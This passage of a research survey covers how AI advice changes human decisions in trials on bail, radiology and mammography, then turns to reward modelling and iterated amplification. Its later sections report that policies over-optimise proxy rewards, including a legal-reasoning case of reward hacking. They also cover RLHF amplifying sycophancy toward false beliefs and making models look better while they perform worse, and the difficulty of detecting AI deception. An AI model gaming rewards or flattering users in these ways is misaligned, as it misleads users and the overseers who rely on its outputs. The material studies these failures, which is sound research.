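| What workers saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Loan data only | 57.5% |
| Loan data and the face, after six rounds of training | 69% |
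| Loan data and a predicted probability of repayment | 70% |
| Machine alone | 73% |

At first the expressions were arbitrary, and workers did worse with the face than without it. Training made the face useful as advice, but no more useful than an ordinary prediction. Hilgard and colleagues wanted to know whether abstract advice would make people think more about the case, and did not expect it to beat predictions with workers who had no expertise in lending. Of the workers who saw the face, 83% said they relied on the loan data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw a prediction.

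The third experiment simulated doctors assessing emergency patients. A patient's true risk depended on diabetes, heart disease and how long they had waited before coming to hospital. Only the doctor knew about the delay, but the model had the patient's race and income, which were correlated with it. A model trained for accuracy used race and income as clues to the delay, and most of the simulated doctors then either failed to add what they knew about the delay or counted it twice.

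| When the simulated doctor adds the delay | Advice trained for accuracy | Advice trained through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| More often if race and income have little weight | 89.4% | 100% |
| The same, but knowing only whether the delay was long | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Always | 67.4% | 100% |
| Never | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The accuracy-trained model was right 89.0% of the time on its own. For the doctors in the first row, the stand-in method learned to leave out race and income, which made room for the doctor's knowledge. It could do this without data on the delay because the true risk was known during training. If two patients have the same record but different risks, the difference must come from something the record omits. The researchers wrote the rules for these doctors, so the perfect scores show what the method can achieve when behaviour follows a simple formula.

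### Learning when to show information

*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) applies the stages to the simpler choice of whether to show a person extra information. Let r₀(x) be the person's chance of error on case x without the information and r₁(x) the chance with it. The value of the information is r₀(x) − r₁(x). If a system can reveal information on only a limited share of cases, the best policy reveals it where its value is highest and never where its value is negative.

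To estimate each risk, Giacchetta and colleagues combine an outcome model with a model of human error:

r(x) = Σ P(Y = y | x) × P(person is wrong | x, Y = y)

where the sum covers every possible answer y. Suppose people without help miss 40% of fraudulent emails and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones, while with help both rates are 20%. If an email has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, r₀ is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19% and r₁ is 20%, so the system should withhold the help. At a 60% chance of fraud, r₀ is 28% and r₁ is still 20%, so the system should offer it.

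The training data included decisions made with and without help on the same cases, but by different people, so the policy suits an average member of the group and may not suit a particular person. In tests on existing human answers about emails, people were right about 79% of the time without help and 76% when they always had it. When the learned policy could offer help on up to 30% of cases, accuracy was about 81%. A simpler policy, which offered help where the outcome model was least certain, never beat giving no help. Uncertainty shows that a case is hard, but not that the information will help a person with it.

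Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies with 545 people in total. Each person classified 20 emails or 20 noisy photographs. For some participants, the learned policy decided when to show an AI's suggestion, while the others could request a limited number of suggestions.

| | Photographs | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, policy decides | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, person decides | 77% | 83% |
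| Suggestions followed, policy decides | 91% | 85% |
| Suggestions followed, person decides | 93% | 96% |

The policy's advantage on photographs was statistically significant, but the small difference on emails was not. People followed unrequested suggestions on emails less often than suggestions they had asked for. If everyone in the policy group had adopted the AI's answer whenever it appeared, their accuracy on emails would have been 85%. This suggests that lower compliance reduced the policy's benefit, although the studies were not designed to test this explanation.

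### How errors pass between stages

Each stage treats the output of earlier stages as correct. Errors in the outcome labels, for example, can grow when the next stage uses those labels to identify mistakes. Suppose a doctor makes 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 100 wrong, and the recorded label is wrong in 5% of cases, whether or not the doctor is right. Comparing the diagnoses with the labels will flag 95 of the real mistakes, plus 45 correct diagnoses whose labels are wrong. Almost a third of the flagged mistakes (45 of 140) are false. For a doctor who is wrong only 5% of the time, half would be false. A system that learns from these flagged mistakes could correct the best doctors when they are right.

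Giacchetta and colleagues calculate a limit on how much estimation errors can raise their policy's error rate. If ε is the root-mean-square error in the estimated value of information, and B* and B̂ are the shares of cases in which the ideal and learned policies reveal information, then the learned policy's error rate exceeds the ideal policy's by at most √(B* + B̂) × ε. With ε = 0.1 and both shares at 30%, that is at most about 7.7 extra errors per 100 cases. This limit holds if people respond as they did in the training data.

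Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes errors worse, because it favours options that the response model overestimates. Suppose 100 versions of the advice would all lead to 70% correct decisions, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 7.5 points too high.

Gradient training can also produce displays unlike any that people have seen. Suppose a developer tests stated confidence levels between 50% and 80%, and finds that acceptance rises steadily from 40% to 70%. A straight line through those results predicts 89% acceptance at 99% confidence. If higher acceptance improves the predicted result, training will push the display towards 99%, where the developer has no evidence about how people respond.

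Hilgard and colleagues found that training the display network generally moved it away from the region where they had collected decisions, so the stand-in became less certain. Their main remedy was to query people again in each round. They also reused decisions from the previous round, limited the stand-in's complexity, and in early rounds stopped training when its uncertainty grew too large. They had no consistent rule for choosing among these measures. New rounds also add noise, since different groups of online workers may behave differently.

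The policy can change people's behaviour even if each message looks familiar. Noti and Chen observed a "scarcity effect", in which people responded more strongly to advice when they received it less often. A response model fitted to data where people received advice on every case would therefore underestimate the effect of a policy that advises only occasionally.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, show what can happen when the assumed response is wrong. In a forecasting game with 69 participants, a company's adviser tried to cancel out the error of a participant's personal AI. If the right answer was 500 and the personal AI said 600, the adviser said 400. Someone who gave both equal weight and ignored their own first guess would have been exactly right. But in an earlier part of the game, participants had on average given a weight of 0.35 to their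 own guess, 0.37 to the adviser and 0.28 to the personal AI. With a first guess of 560, those weights give

0.35 × 560 + 0.37 × 400 + 0.28 × 600 = 512

Adjusted advice led to an average error of 24.9 in the game instead of zero. Ordinary advice led to an average error of 30.3, but the difference was estimated too imprecisely to show that the adjustment helped. The adviser used the correct answer to calculate its recommendation, which a real adviser could not do, so the remaining error came entirely from how people incorporated the advice.

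Some developers replace people with language models that imitate them, which makes new queries easier to run. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares such imitations with real customers and warns that they can match overall behaviour but get wrong the specific behaviour a decision depends on. After a sales pitch, real customers deliberated 45% of the time and simulated ones 75%. When the seller pushed to close the sale, the simulated customers resisted about half as much as real ones. A sales agent trained on the simulation would learn that pressure works better than it does.

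These imitations also depend on how similar a task is to their training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, to study a task close to those in its training data. The paper recommends returning to human participants as tasks become less similar to the training tasks.

Another approach is to have the simulated person copy recorded actions instead of extrapolating to ones that nobody took. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), an assistant learns to help a person operate a robot remotely by training with a simulated pilot, which finds the most similar moments in recordings of human pilots and copies what they did. This requires little data, but it assumes that people steer in much the same way with and without assistance. The assistant can also move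 the robot into positions that appear in none of the recordings, where even the closest match may be a poor guide to what a person would do. The simulated pilot copies short sequences of actions instead of single ones, with small random variations, to make training more robust.

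## How can a joint system be tested?

To confirm that advice improves real decisions, a developer has to observe people working with the system and separate the effect of the advice from everything else that differs between cases. A response model or a simulated person can help the developer choose between versions of the advice, but neither can replace this test. Held-out accuracy cannot replace it either, because it compares the model's output with a label and leaves out what the person decides.

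### What logs leave out

McLaughlin and Spiess point out that estimating an advice policy's triage effect takes different data from estimating its response effect. A developer who knows the potential outcomes and people's unaided decisions can estimate the triage effect of any rule, even one that nobody has used. The response effect depends on how people behave under the rule, so without further assumptions a developer can estimate it only for rules that people have already worked with.

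Suppose a hospital's model recommends treatment when the predicted risk is above 50%, and doctors follow 80% of those recommendations. Lowering the threshold to 30% would change the advice only for patients with a risk between 30% and 50%, and the logs contain no cases where the model recommended treating such a patient. Doctors might follow the new recommendations less than 80% of the time, because these patients look healthier. They might also take "treat" recommendations less seriously for the sicker patients, whose advice would not change.

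Responses can change even when the rule stays in place. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. A response model fitted to the early logs would have been out of date by then. The fall in rejections doesn't show whether diagnoses improved, since it could reflect either well-founded trust or less careful checking.

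### Randomising the advice

The direct test is to assign advice at random and compare the groups' average outcomes, whether or not people followed the advice. Medical researchers call this an intent-to-treat comparison because they compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if they never took it.

Comparing cases where people followed a model's advice with cases where they rejected it can give a badly misleading estimate of the advice's effect. Suppose the advice never changes a doctor's mind. The doctor agrees with it on easy cases, where their accuracy is 95%, and disagrees on hard ones, where their accuracy is 60%. Following the advice then appears to raise accuracy by 35 percentage points. Randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the advice would correctly show no effect.

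An experimenter can randomise by case or by person. If each doctor receives advice on a random half of their cases, differences in skill between doctors cancel out. But a doctor may apply what they learned from advice on one case to later cases without advice. Assigning each doctor to a single rule avoids this and lets them experience the rule as they would in practice, but the experiment then needs more doctors.

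McLaughlin and Spiess's method of combining the best advice from several randomised policies relies on intent-to-treat comparisons. If V_k(x) is the average outcome for cases with record x under rule f_k, their intent-to-treat rule is

f(x) = f_k*(x), where k* is the rule with the largest V_k(x)

Here is an invented trial with equal numbers of two kinds of patient:

| Patients | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Intent-to-treat rule |
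|---|---|---|---|
| Raised marker | "treat": 70% recover | no recommendation: 80% recover | no recommendation |
| Normal marker | "treat": 60% recover | "do not treat": 50% recover | "treat" |

Each tested rule leads to an average recovery rate of 65%. The combined rule should reach 70%, and the designer does not have to know who complied or why.

That prediction depends on an assumption that McLaughlin and Spiess call invariance. If A_f is a person's active decision under rule f and C_f is whether they comply, then for any two rules f and g,

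(A_f, C_f) = (A_g, C_g)

In other words, people respond to a given recommendation in the same way whichever rule issued it.

### When a rule says "yes" to nearly everyone

Invariance may fail if an algorithm recommends hiring everybody, and an intent-to-treat rule can produce exactly this kind of algorithm.

Suppose a firm has 20 applicants of each of five types, and 12 of each type are good. Managers without advice hire half of each type at random, so they make 10 correct decisions per type, or 50 in total. The firm tests five rules, each of which recommends hiring one type and makes no recommendation on the others. Managers follow the occasional "hire" recommendation, which raises the number of correct decisions for that type from 10 to 12.

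The intent-to-treat rule combines the five successes and recommends hiring all 100 applicants, with a predicted total of 60 correct decisions. But a message that appears on every application contains no information about how applicants differ. If managers begin to ignore it, they go back to 50 correct decisions. The trial could not have shown this, because nobody in it saw "hire" on more than a fifth of applications.

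Some experiments allow a check of invariance. McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment included two pairs of algorithms, and the algorithms within each pair differed only in their advice on applicants of type E. If invariance held, changing that advice would have had the same effect in both pairs.

| Advice on types B and C | Correct decisions with "hire" for type E | Correct decisions with "don't hire" for type E | Difference |
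|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 76.2% | 81.6% | +5.4 points |
| None | 78.8% | 80.1% | +1.3 points |

The two differences are 4.1 points apart. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for that gap, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. People's response to the advice on type E seems to have depended on what the algorithm did in other cases. This may be why the intent-to-treat rule for that experiment did not select the most successful algorithm.

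A developer can guard against this failure by running the combined rule as a new arm in another experiment. McLaughlin and Spiess likewise describe the intent-to-treat rule as a first step towards adaptive experiments that learn how people respond.

### Comparing decisions when some outcomes are missing

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can reveal whether advice reduces a court's errors, even though selective labels make those errors hard to count.

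A judge can make two kinds of error at a bail hearing. A false negative is releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A false positive is demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well if released without it. If a false positive costs ℓ times as much as a false negative, the judge's average loss is

share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

The court can count false negatives, but not false positives. But random assignment means the groups with and without advice should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. The judge either releases such a person, and the court observes the good behaviour, or wrongly demands bail. Any increase in the share of people correctly released should therefore equal the fall in the share wrongly required to post bail.

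Take an invented trial with 1,000 arrestees in each group:

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then misbehaved | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Released, then behaved well | 600 | 620 | +20 |
| Given bail, would have behaved well | unknown | unknown | −20 |

The advice prevented 30 errors per 1,000 cases, although nobody knows how many errors the judge made in either group. In general,

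change in loss = change in share released who misbehaved − ℓ × change in share released who behaved well

This requires the advice to affect behaviour only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore assume that arrestees do not know whether the judge saw a recommendation. They also assume that advice on one case does not influence the judge's decision on another, and they analyse only first arrests to make that second assumption more plausible.

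The same data give only a range for how an algorithm would do alone, because no group in the trial had its cases decided by the algorithm. If the judge released someone, the outcome is on record whatever the algorithm recommended. If both chose bail, they made the same decision, so the case does not affect the comparison. The uncertainty comes from cases where the algorithm would have released someone but the judge demanded bail. One of them was wrong in each of these cases, but the court cannot tell which. The range is narrow when such cases are rare.

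### The pretrial trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. An earlier paper by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describes it as the first field experiment on how risk scores affect judges. Previous studies had relied on observational data or hypothetical cases.

The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrestee will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly selected half of cases. Interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

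| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see the tool's output (943 cases) | Judge saw the tool's output (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendations raised the judge's agreement with them from 69.9% to 75.5%. The overall rate of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, because the recommendations led the judge to impose bail in some cases and order release in others. The changes in total errors, false negatives and false positives were not statistically significant for any of the three kinds of misconduct.

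If the recommendations only ever moved the judge towards the tool's choice, they changed about 6% of decisions, so they could not have raised or lowered the error rate by more than about six percentage points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following the tool automatically would produce substantially more false positives than the judge did, and significantly more errors overall when the outcome was violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge. These conclusions hold despite the missing outcomes. Unresolved cases made up 7.4% of the group in which the judge saw the recommendations. Each could count for or against the tool, so if both kinds of error are weighted equally, the comparison could vary over a range of up to about 15 percentage points. Other information in the trial can narrow that range.

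Ben-Michael and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result. Their measure is also based only on how people would behave if released on a signature bond, so it does not distinguish between people who would miss court only without cash bail and people who would miss it either way.

### What experiments have found on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied how often people and AI do better together. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

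| Joint performance compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
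| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but a person working with AI usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to establish a gain on those tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

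One set of experiments in the meta-analysis tested several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Because the AI's accuracy was the same in both tasks, nobody could have used it to predict which combination would do better than both the person and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

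The results varied widely. Sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular system. The experiments also predate today's models. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, and their average result was positive but very uncertain (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87).

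A newer analysis suggests that the design of the experiments explains part of the poor average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and recorded whether participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers had any condition with feedback.

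| | g without feedback | g with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations seem to have helped mainly when people could find out whether the AI had been right. But the interval for studies with both explanations and feedback runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

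### Radiologists with and without predictions

An average result can hide a lot of variation, as the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows. AI predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

The radiologists did use the predictions, moving their own estimates towards the AI's. This improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was unsure. The predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

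Radiologists can make the AI's advice harmful by ignoring its overlap with their own evidence. Their other mistake, giving the AI too little weight, would never do this by itself. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that if radiologists combined the information correctly, it would be best to assign many more cases to a radiologist with AI assistance, so training radiologists could matter as much as changing the model.

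Each of the experiment's three designs has a weakness. In one, radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions and might have remembered some of them, despite the gaps between sessions. In another, they never saw the same patient twice, so comparisons involve different patients. In the third, they always read a case without the AI first and then with it, so their first answer might have anchored them. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of reading affected diagnostic quality, although radiologists became faster as they got used to the interface.

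### Mammography screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is a success on a much larger scale. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

The AI helped radiologists detect cancers and determined how many of them read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, it scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

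| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also cites earlier analyses of the trial, which found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload and a 29% increase in cancer detection.

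The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening did not lead to many more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit, but it does not establish a reduction. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger.

Based on the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the standard group, while there were about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, not from a fall in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared only in later rounds or never caused symptoms. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, so the gain did not come only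 from finding more in-situ cancers.

### What the results reveal about training

Most of these tests compared a system with no system, and only a few compared models trained for different objectives.

| Test | What varied between groups | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring experiment | the recommendation rule and its explanation | the choice of rule |
| Pretrial trial | whether the judge saw the tool's output | this tool, presented in this way |
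| Radiology experiment | access to AI predictions and clinical history | access to each kind of information |
| MASAI | the whole reading procedure | the procedure as a package |
| Meta-analysis | people alone, AI alone or both | working together, averaged over many designs |

The differences in the hiring experiment can be attributed largely to the rule, because subjects in every advised group had the same task, pay and interface. The randomised experiments by Mahmood and colleagues also provide direct evidence about training, because they compared an accuracy-trained model with one weighted by people's confidence. The meta-analysis does not show that accuracy training caused the average loss, since a lack of feedback, weak incentives or an unhelpful display could have produced the same result. MASAI does not show that the software's training objective was the best one, because the gain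 may have come from how the procedure used the risk scores, for instance by concentrating second readings on the riskiest mammograms.

Byun and Wilder's comparison of human and language model forecasts provides some indirect evidence that training matters. They found that the errors of the two were positively correlated, which makes it hard for even a rational person to be sure of benefiting from the model. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. They suggest addressing this by training models explicitly to supply complementary information, but they did not test whether a model trained that way would improve people's decisions.

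Changes in workload can hide a tool's effect on decisions. While Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied the pulmonary embolism tool, scans rose by 16% and each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, with no change in reading speed or patient mortality. If the tool improved diagnoses but the extra work made them worse, the two effects could cancel out. A hospital might still consider this a success, but it would not know whether the tool's advice improved diagnoses.

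Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that accuracy alone can also hide problems. The usual test of complementarity checks only whether the joint system makes fewer errors than either people or the model alone, however small the gain or however many resources it takes. Suppose that people alone and the model alone are each right for 90% of patients in every group. If the joint system is right for 92% of a group of 900 patients but only 80% of a group of 100, it passes the test with 90.8% overall, despite doubling the error rate in the smaller group. A trial should therefore report results by group, along with the time people spent.

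To isolate the effect of the training objective, a developer would randomly assign people to models trained in different ways and keep the display, incentives, feedback and workload the same. Such an experiment may have to be large. Suppose two models give different advice on 10% of cases, people follow the advice in half of those, and the new model is right in 60% of the disagreements. The new model then improves joint decisions by only 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1 percentage point. If joint decisions are about 80% accurate, a developer would need about 25,000 independent cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

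Comparing only the cases where the models disagree is much more efficient. The difference on those cases is 10 points, so about 390 of them per group are enough, and the developer could find that many among about 3,900 cases per group. But this shortcut depends on invariance. If one model's advice on the disputed cases changes how far people trust it on the others, the developer has to compare every case.

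## How do AI developers make training labels from people assisted by models?

An experiment on joint decisions needs some way to tell which decisions were right, such as a confirmed diagnosis. Many tasks that developers want language models to do have no such check. If a model compares two designs for a city's transit system, nobody knows the correct answer, and the results of building one would take about ten years to appear. Developers therefore use human judgments as labels. When the task is hard to judge, they may also have a model help the human judges, which makes the label a joint decision.

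*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do them or judge the result.

### Reward modelling

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. In reward modelling, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model r to predict these choices by supervised learning. The input is the prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and the label is the person's choice. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

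P(person prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

If one response scores a point more than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. Training minimises the average log loss on the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its predictions.

The developer then trains a language model, known in this setting as the policy π, to produce responses with high scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective:

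E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second penalizes moving away from the starting model, π_ref. KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler alternative, best-of-N, generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

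### What the fit leaves out

A reward model is a supervised proxy fitted to people's comparisons of responses. Training then moves the policy towards whatever responses score highest, including ones that were too rare to matter when the developer fitted the reward model.

A small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the effect. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that only the rare answer has. The rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

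| Penalty λ | Probability of each answer | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because the learned reward ranks the two common answers correctly. Stronger optimisation can lead to what researchers call over-optimisation, where the learned reward rises further but the answers become worse than they were before training.

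*Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a case in legal reasoning where the proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and length. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which a developer has M comparisons and limits the KL divergence to K. They prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

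√min{log M, K}

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that once K exceeds about log M, moving the policy further from its starting point brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, used them to choose among as many as 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true reward they reached. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation as the number of comparisons, M, grew. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, but a straight line in M explained only 57.1%.

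Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and refit the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

The large model in Aouad and colleagues' experiments defined the true reward, so its judgments, unlike people's, could not be systematically wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse what happens when raters favour responses that agree with a user's false belief.

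Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response to the correcting one in 60% of comparisons. The fitted reward is then higher for agreeing than for correcting by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time and λ is 0.2, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/0.2), or about 7.6, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time. More comparisons would only estimate the raters' preference more precisely.

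To see how often real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took prompts that contained a false belief and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

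They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would bring agreement back to 30%. They prove that the penalty makes the smallest change to the trained policy that prevents this agreement from increasing, but they did not test it. A developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

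People may also not notice when a model becomes more persuasive instead of more correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which human ratings of a model's performance rose by 9.4 points after RLHF, while its actual performance fell by 1.8.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one. Suppose a reward model scores gibberish at −1 and the three answers a policy is likely to produce at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. The ranking may be perfect, but the policy gains almost no reward by switching between the likely answers, so it barely changes. A reward model that scored the same answers 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 would rank one pair wrongly but push the policy much harder towards the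 best answer.

Training speed therefore depends on the variance of the reward among the policy's likely responses. If that variance falls by a factor of 1,000, Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time rises tenfold. The variance differs between policies, so a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another, and the most accurate reward model is not always the most useful, as with predictors used to advise clinicians.

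### Iterated amplification

Comparisons between responses are of little use if people cannot judge either one. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person works out an answer with help from the model being trained, and the model then learns from that answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model.

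Let H be the person and X the model. Training runs four processes in parallel:

1. H takes a question, breaks it into subquestions, gets X's answer to each, and combines them into a final answer. The developer records every choice H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict those choices.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions, without the person.
4. X learns by supervised learning to give those answers directly.

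At first X answers at random, so the labels effectively come from the person alone. Once X can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and X then learns from those answers.

H′ is a response model because it predicts what the person will do after seeing X's output. As X changes, it produces outputs unlike any in the earlier records, so the developer has to keep collecting new decisions from the person.

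Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. One of them gives a rule σ that sends each of 64 items to another item, and asks where an item ends up after k steps. A long journey can be split in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

H finds an item's position after four steps by asking X where it is after two, then where it goes from there in two more. H can look up single steps, and so can work out two or three without help. Once X has learned those, H can use X to answer questions about four to seven steps, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions.

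X learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question, but H had to break down only 6,000 to 24,000 questions per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

No people took part in the tests, however. H was a hand-written algorithm that always broke the question down correctly. The tests show that training can remain stable when the model helps produce its own labels, but they don't show whether people can break real problems into useful parts.

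Iterated amplification also differs from the team objectives described earlier in that its label is the joint decision itself, rather than a recorded outcome that could show the decision was wrong. If the person regularly combines the subanswers badly, X learns to do the same, and errors can pass from one round to the next. *An overview of 11 proposals* adds a safeguard in which the person and model together inspect the model as it changes during training.

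*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers have tried since. Some have split tasks such as summarising books and monitoring untrusted AI systems into subtasks. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that giving people subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not the original question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

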